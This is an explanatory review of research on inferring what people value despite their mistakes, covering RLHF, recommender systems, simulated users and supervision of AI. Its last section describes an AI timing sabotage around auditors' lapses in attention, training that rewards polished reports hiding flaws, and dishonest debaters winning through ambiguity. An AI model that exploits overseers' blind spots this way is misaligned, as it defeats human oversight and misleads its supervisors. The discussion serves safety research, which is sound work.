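These comparisons all use people's stated choices as the standard. People may give too much weight to age at death because it is easy to compare, and writers may share that tendency. GPT-5.4's answers would then match people's choices but be wrong about what makes a life good for them. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing models on decisions where the best answer is known but people often get it wrong.

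### Use response times

Choice frequencies can mislead even when people make no systematic mistakes. Suppose fruit is better for someone by 1 point on 60% of days, and cake is better by 4 points on the other 40%. She takes fruit more often, yet on average cake is better by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 point. The logit model assumes that such lopsided shocks don't occur.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show that response times can replace that assumption. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. This woman would therefore be slow when she takes fruit and quick when she takes cake, so we would know not to infer her preference from how often she chooses each. If she were at least as quick with fruit, we could conclude that she prefers it.

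Response times separate preferences from random noise, but not from temptation. If the office worker grabs the cake at once, it may be because she loves it or because she can't resist it.

### Choose where to observe people

As we saw with the man at the gym, watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal a reward that one environment leaves ambiguous. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) work out which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. An environment is informative if a small change in the person's reward would noticeably change what they do there.

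Suppose we know how often the man normally goes to the gym and want to measure how much he dislikes it. On days when the equipment is broken, he would go less than 1% of the time, so we would need to watch him on hundreds of those days to get a precise estimate. On days when the instructor is away, he goes 38% of the time, and each of those days gives us about nine times as much information. These figures depend on how much he dislikes the gym, which we don't know yet, so the researchers' algorithm first tries every environment in turn to get a rough estimate. It then picks the environment that should add the most new information.

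In their experiments, this method learned an equally useful reward from as few as one-fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. They assume that the person acts optimally apart from a known amount of noise. If she doesn't, their guarantee weakens in proportion to the reward she loses through her mistakes. Changing the environment doesn't remove the need for an assumption about mistakes, because the five explanations of the office worker's snacks predict the same choices in every environment.

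### Watch people learn

Some mistakes disappear with experience. A person with a new film subscription might try several genres before finding that she likes thrillers best. Counting all her choices equally would overstate how much she likes the genres she gave up.

If we assume only that a person makes serious mistakes less and less often, we can learn what she likes best but not how she ranks the other options. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if we then recommend whatever she chose last, our total loss will exceed hers by at most the value of one choice.

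If we assume she ends up choosing by the logit rule, we can also recover how strong her preferences are. Suppose she eventually watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. Taking the logarithms of these frequencies and shifting them to sum to zero gives rewards of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Her early experiments distort the frequencies at first, but their share of the record shrinks as she makes more choices.

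### Test for a suspected bias

Other mistakes persist. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misperceive the results of their own choices. In its model, a person repeatedly picks one of several options, sees whether it succeeded, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

First, suppose she always recognises a success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time will seem to work 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70% of the time. She will then behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option works 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees her actions but not the results cannot tell the two apart.

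Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what a person already believes. The more confident she is in an option, the more of its failures she explains away. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person may keep choosing an inferior option forever. But an observer who can change the results can expose the bias by making the option fail several times in a row.

Suppose a person's experience with an option is equivalent to nine successes and one failure, so she estimates its success rate at 90%. The observer then makes it fail ten times. If she is unbiased, she now counts nine successes in twenty, lowers her estimate to 45%, and probably switches to something else. If she sees all ten failures as successes, she raises her estimate to 95% and stays with the option. If she is confident enough at the start and the observer forces enough failures, her next choice alone reveals whether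 she has this bias, with any desired reliability.

The test doesn't work for every bias. If someone overlooks some successes but always notices failures, she will react to the forced failures as an unbiased person would. The observer also needs a specific bias in mind, and has to deliberately make things go wrong for the person. Making the office worker's order forms private would be a gentler way to test whether she orders fruit for show.

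### Does joint estimation recover a known answer?

We can test a method for inferring preferences by giving a language model a preference and seeing whether the method finds it, which we can't do with a person's true preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this with three models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They instructed each model to adopt various priorities, such as caring only about the environment or giving equal weight to its own money and another player's. The models then played three games in which these aims could conflict.

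The researchers estimated preferences and mistakes together. Their utility function has weights on money, inequality and the environment, plus a number for how much of the weight on money goes to the other player. The choice rule allows for logit noise, impatience, a habit of repeating the last action, decisions that look only one step ahead, and purely random choices. Leaving the first three inside *P*, the probability of action *a* is

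(1 − ε)[(1 − ω)*P*_full(*a*) + ω*P*_one(*a*)] + ε/*n*

where ε is the chance of a random choice, ω is the chance of looking only one step ahead, and *n* is the number of actions. This allows a small contribution to a common fund to come from selfishness or from poor planning, and the method keeps both explanations if the data fit both.

The estimates had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.92 with the assigned values, depending on the game. The method clearly separated extreme priorities but often blurred moderate ones:

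| Assigned priority | Assigned value | Average estimate in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of inequality | 1 | 0.98 |
| Moderate liking for inequality | −0.5 | −0.27 |
| Half the weight on money | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| A third of the weight on money | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The largest error was for models told to care only about the environment. Their estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss and 0.88 in one about contributing to a common fund, but 0.42 in one about using up a shared resource. This may be because taking less in the resource game will often earn a player more money as well as protect the resource, which makes the two motives harder to tell apart.

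The models may also have failed to follow their instructions in that game, in which case the low estimate would be correct. Abels and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations, because they know which priorities they assigned to the models but not whether those priorities guided the models' choices. They also found that models with no assigned priorities gave about equal weight to their own money and the other player's in standard questionnaires for measuring preferences, but almost no weight to the other player's money in the games.

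The conditions were also easier than they would be with people. The researchers told the models exactly how the other player would behave, collected choices in 500 versions of each game, and assigned preferences that their utility function could express. They assigned no mistakes, so the test can't show whether the method correctly estimates how often a model plans badly or chooses at random.

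## Where could these methods help AI systems learn what people value?

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe a school that has money to help some of its students pass their final exam. The school trains a model on past records to predict which students the help will work for, and offers it to them. Even accurate predictions leave out how much each student would gain from passing.

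AI developers face the same gap when they build systems around people's behaviour. The methods in the previous sections could help in at least four places:

| Use | The evidence | The goal | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Which of two answers a rater picks | The answer the rater would pick without bias or false beliefs | A choice rule that allows for both |
| Recommending content | Clicks and viewing time | Content the user is glad to have seen | A model of a user with an impulsive and a reflective self |
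| Training and testing assistants | Past conversations | An assistant that helps real people | A behaviour predictor that plays the user |
| Supervising AI | People's verdicts on an AI's work | Whether the work is good | A model of when people misjudge it |

Systems that train on feedback or recommend content have to infer what people value, because they act on the answer. A simulated user only has to behave like a real one, though the people training an assistant with it must still decide what counts as helping. If there is an agreed way to check the work, such as running a computer program to see whether it works, then allowing for supervisors' errors only requires predicting those errors.

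### Giving biased feedback less weight

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which allows for random mistakes but not for mistakes that most people make. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist activist than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every activist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on such judgements will score the mistaken answer higher, and hiring more raters will not fix this.

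Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own weight *w* (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

AI researchers call *w* the rationality parameter and normally use one value for all comparisons. In the new method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability *D* that a rater's pick reflects a known bias. The weight then falls as *D* rises:

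*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(θ − *D*)))

Here θ is the value of *D* at which *w* is one half, and *k* controls how sharply *w* falls around that point. If θ is 0.5 and *k* is 10, a pick with a 10% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.018.

Suppose three out of four raters choose the mistaken answer about Linda. If every pick has a weight of 1, the best-fitting scores put the mistaken answer 1.1 points ahead. If the judge gives the mistaken picks a *D* of 0.9 and the correct pick a *D* of 0.1, the best-fitting scores put the correct answer 3.6 points ahead. The correct pick keeps almost full weight because the judge assesses each pick and not just the question.

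Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They simulated raters who often preferred the biased answer, trained reward models on those preferences, and used the reward models to fine-tune a language model. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model answered new questions correctly. Before fine-tuning, it answered 42.4% correctly.

| Share of comparisons won by the biased answer | Same weight for all | Adjusted weights |
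|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3/4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5/6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Choosing a different fixed weight did not help, since that only rescales the scores.

The method works only if the judge can recognise the bias. Compared with fixed weights, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used a small set of questions with known answers to correct the judge and to choose *k* and θ.

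These results show that the method can remove a bias when there is a correct answer and the judge can roughly identify it. Because the raters were simulated, the results don't show that the method can find out what real raters want. The method also relies on a normative assumption, which is the judge's view of what counts as a bias. For the office worker's snacks, the formula would favour fruit if the judge treated cake from the trolley as a lapse, and cake if the judge treated her fruit order as being for show.

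Horter and colleagues accept that using a language model to overrule what people say risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret feedback only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, where one answer is provably wrong, but a weaker one for impatience or a dislike of losses, which some people would defend on reflection.

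### What raters believe about the AI

Raters may also give misleading feedback because they are wrong about what the AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose reaching the destination by the cliff road is worth 1, falling off −1, and taking the long road 0. A rater who thinks the car would fall 10% of the time values the cliff road at 0.8 and prefers it, while one who thinks it would fall 60% of the time values it at −0.2 and prefers the long road. They want the same thing but give opposite feedback because their beliefs differ, much like Manski's proposers in the ultimatum game.

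The regret model, which we applied to the clips of the man at the gym, assumes that the AI will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues instead calculate each action's value by assuming that the AI will then act as the rater expects, and they put the result into the same logit formula.

They argue that raters should ideally expect the best behaviour that training can produce, which may be far from perfect. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained AI's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. At β = 0.9, this limit is ten times the rater's error. The proof assumes that raters make no random mistakes and that the AI can learn a separate action for each state.

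In a simulation, an AI had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, but could not avoid acting at random some of the time. Simulated raters gave feedback based on their beliefs about how often this happened:

| Share of random actions | Average reward if raters expect none | Average reward if raters expect the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 30% | −4.1 | −3.7 |
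| 50% | −8.5 | −7.4 |

Accurate beliefs about the AI's reliability helped raters train it when it was very unreliable, because raters who expected perfect control taught it to walk along the cliff edge. But when the AI was unreliable 10% of the time, raters who wrongly expected perfection trained a better AI. The theory is therefore only a rough guide to which beliefs work best.

Dandekar and colleagues also recruited 259 people for an experiment and analysed answers from 138 of them. One third first watched a simulated car drive well, one third watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving did (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed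 significantly from the people who had seen no video.

A developer who ignored this would conclude that the first two groups wanted different things from a car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical recordings of the AI before they give feedback. They warn that a developer could also show only flattering recordings to get the feedback it wants. A model of how beliefs affect feedback would help a developer do either.

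### Recommendations for an impulsive user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a social media platform can make the same mistake as the smart pantry. The platform's real goal is to please its users, but its only data is how long they stay.

In the model, a user watches one video after another. Each is worth *v* on average to her reflective self while she is interested, and costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, she stays interested with probability *q*. Once she loses interest, her reflective self wants to leave, but with probability *p* her impulsive self starts another video anyway. She gets nothing from these extra videos and still loses *W* each time. Adding up the two phases gives

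average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if the average benefit is not negative. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Videos per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
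| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the length of her sessions, but one doubles the benefit she gets from them and the other leaves her no better off than if she had never opened the app. The platform can't tell from session lengths alone which change happened.

If the platform makes its videos any more tempting than in the last row, she stops using it altogether. Until then, the platform sees only rising engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this matches a familiar pattern of heavy users suddenly deleting their accounts.

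More tempting videos may also be more enjoyable, so temptation is not always bad for her. Suppose *v* is 2 + *p*. Her benefit then rises until *p* is about 0.55, where she gets 6.5 from each session. Session length keeps rising until *p* is about 0.90, where she watches 14.5 videos and her benefit is again zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only until *p* reaches about 0.55, after which she watches more but benefits less.

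The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The same normative assumption underlies trusting the office worker's advance orders over her trolley choices. A platform that accepts this assumption could look at how often users come back, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to return.

A model of people's errors can also be used against them. The office worker takes cake 20% of the time when she orders ahead and 60% of the time from the trolley, so a caterer who earns more from cake can abolish the order forms and sell her three times as much on the days she used to order ahead. He needs to know only those two rates, not whether she wants the cake. Exploiting a mistake therefore requires less knowledge than correcting it, and a platform that maximises viewing time can exploit people's mistakes without anyone intending it to.

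### Do people want what they click on?

The best evidence comes from an audit of Twitter in February 2023. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

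Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and hostility towards political opponents. Experiments inside Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so engagement and stated preferences clearly diverge for politics, though the audit shows little sign of a conflict for tweets in general.

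Other studies find larger gaps. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, and the results were less similar to an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports, from an analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots, that people drifted away from what they had set out to do in about 60% of sessions, and that they regretted these sessions most. Regret is useful evidence because it comes from the same person after she has seen the content, though she is still judging in one frame a choice she made in another.

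Recommendations also change the behaviour that a platform later learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from this, and the users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. An analyst who saw only the later records could mistake the campaign's effect for a preference that users already had before it.

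Users can try to take advantage of this by ignoring tempting videos so that the algorithm later shows them fewer. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses how much foresight users need for this strategy to work. In its model, the reflective self decides whether to start watching and the impulsive self decides when to stop. Impatient people probably have the greatest need to retrain the algorithm, but they also find it hardest, because it means giving up something now for a better feed later.

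### Asking people directly

A platform could avoid much of this inference by asking users what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews with users. Participants preferred these feeds to a baseline 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time. The way users are asked seems to matter a good deal, because when people filled in a structured form instead, they were almost evenly split between the resulting feed and the baseline.

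*Compass* (2026) tests a system that lets people say, as they use a feed, what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid. Compared with a baseline, its feeds contained more of what people had asked for, and people spent a larger share of their viewing time on that content. This suggests that people acted at least partly on their stated preferences. The baseline feeds also moved towards what people wanted over the course of the study, so part of the system's advantage was that it adapted faster.

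Stated preferences have their own problems. Milli and colleagues simulated a Twitter feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Relying on considered answers reduced favouritism towards people's own group in the Facebook audit from the first section, but may have increased it on Twitter, so we can't assume that reflection makes people more open-minded.

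Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. But the researchers chose that rule themselves rather than deriving it from the users' answers.

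Someone may also watch hundreds of videos for every survey question she answers, so platforms still need a model to predict what she would say about the rest. Predicting her answers is better than predicting her clicks if we trust her answers more. The prediction is ordinary machine learning, and we make a claim about what she values only when we decide to trust her answers.

### Training assistants on simulated users

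Developers increasingly train AI assistants in conversations with simulated users, because real users are slow and expensive. The usual simulator is a language model told to play a person with a certain goal. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared this kind of simulator with one fine-tuned on what real people had typed to chatbots. They trained otherwise identical assistants with each simulator, then had 283 people work on writing tasks with two assistants side by side.

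People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time. The assistants' scores with simulated users, out of 100, help to explain why:

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
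| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The first trained assistant had learned to handle cooperative users who explain themselves clearly. It did much worse with a simulator that, like people, left things out and was sometimes vague. Using a larger language model for the role-play did not produce a significantly better assistant, but fine-tuning a larger simulator did.

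In this set-up, the simulator only has to predict what a user would type. Other language models scored the conversations, with access to a summary of what the original user had wanted, which a language model had inferred from the real conversation. What people want is therefore judged in the summary and the scoring, and a more realistic simulator can't correct a summary that lists a passing request as the user's real aim.

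An assistant trained to please can also reinforce a user's mistakes. Biechy and colleagues describe a loop in which a language model agrees with what the user already believes, so she never sees the evidence that would change her mind. She keeps following the advice, and the assistant treats this as a sign that she likes it. Their test for confirmation bias, which makes an option fail several times in a row, could help an assistant detect this loop. A company could use the same test to find customers who will stay loyal to a failing product.

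### How realistic are simulated users?

Developers also use simulated users to test assistants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The same AI agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never wrote a short message. Simulators also tended to give all the necessary details at once and complained less.

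When asked to rate the agent, simulated users rated conversation quality too generously. The automatic score, which checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database, did not match people's opinions either. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be at best partly successful.

Four simulators trained specifically to imitate people did not close the gap. One of them, UserLM, was trained on the same collection of conversations as Suh and colleagues' successful simulator. Zhou and colleagues think such models are bad at following the detailed instructions in these tasks. A simulator that is useful for training can therefore still be a poor way to test a particular service.

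Simulators also represent some people worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks so that an agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%. With real users, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for American speakers of standard English, but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and 33.4% for AAVE speakers aged 55 or over. A developer who relied on the simulation would have estimated the agent's success rate accurately for the standard English speakers but overestimated it for the AAVE speakers.

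Seshadri and colleagues also compared success rates at each level of difficulty. The average gap between real and simulated users was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of standard English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of both gaps may be an artefact, because the researchers defined difficulty using only five simulated runs. If simulated users succeed at a task 20% of the time, they will fail all five runs about a third of the time, making the task look impossible. But everyone faced the same pool of tasks, so this artefact doesn't explain why one group had a lower success rate.

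Checks on simulators can also miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built ten faults into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or accepting broken work. Four existing sets of checks detected at most six of the ten. None detected simulated users that favoured a particular agent, and some overall scores were higher for simulated users that accepted broken work. A new set of checks detected all ten faults, but the same researchers designed both the checks and the faults. When they applied the new checks to six simulators, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users.

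It therefore makes sense to use simulators to find problems cheaply, then test with real people, including people from groups the simulator represents badly. Simulated users that are accurate on average can still leave out what a minority wants, and training on them would not teach an assistant those preferences.

### Allowing for supervisors' mistakes

As AI systems take on harder work, people will increasingly have to judge answers they could not have produced. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers the mistakes people are likely to make in these judgements. It considers raters who know less than the AI they are judging and may have help from weaker AI systems. It assumes that each piece of work has a real quality, even if nobody can see it immediately. The agenda mostly poses questions, so it offers ideas researchers might try rather than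 evidence of what works.

One proposal is to combine the verdicts of several raters, giving more weight to those who are confident or usually right. This works well if their mistakes are independent. If each of eleven raters has a 70% chance of judging an answer correctly, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if the question is misleading, like the one about Linda, each rater might have only a 30% chance, and the majority will be right 8% of the time. A model of supervisors' errors could identify such questions in advance and send them to experts.

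AISI also asks whether raters do better if they discuss their verdicts first or have more time, and whether they rely too much or too little on AI assistants. Developers could test these questions on work whose quality they already know, such as programs with deliberate bugs. They could then learn when raters make mistakes, just as an analyst learns an umpire's errors by comparing the calls with the official strike zone. Predicting mistakes is enough here because developers already know the correct verdicts.

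That approach does not extend to questions such as whether an answer is too blunt or a joke is in bad taste. If supervisors disagree about these, a model can predict each supervisor's judgement, but there is no independently known answer to show who is mistaken. Treating the minority's judgements as errors would build the majority's values into the AI, and the model's predictions would look just as accurate.

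Some supervisors will check a long stream of AI actions for rare signs of sabotage. AISI expects their attention to decline when nearly everything they see is harmless. If a model could predict when an auditor is likely to miss something, the developer could add a second auditor or insert test cases. But an AI with access to the same predictions could use them to time its sabotage.

Even without such access, ordinary training can teach an AI to exploit its supervisors' mistakes. If raters approve 80% of sound reports and 85% of polished reports with a hidden flaw, training on their approval will favour the flawed ones. In OpenAI experiments where people judged debates, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws. Developers who model supervisors' errors therefore have good reason to keep some test cases out of training, to check whether the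 AI has become better at the work or only at getting it approved.
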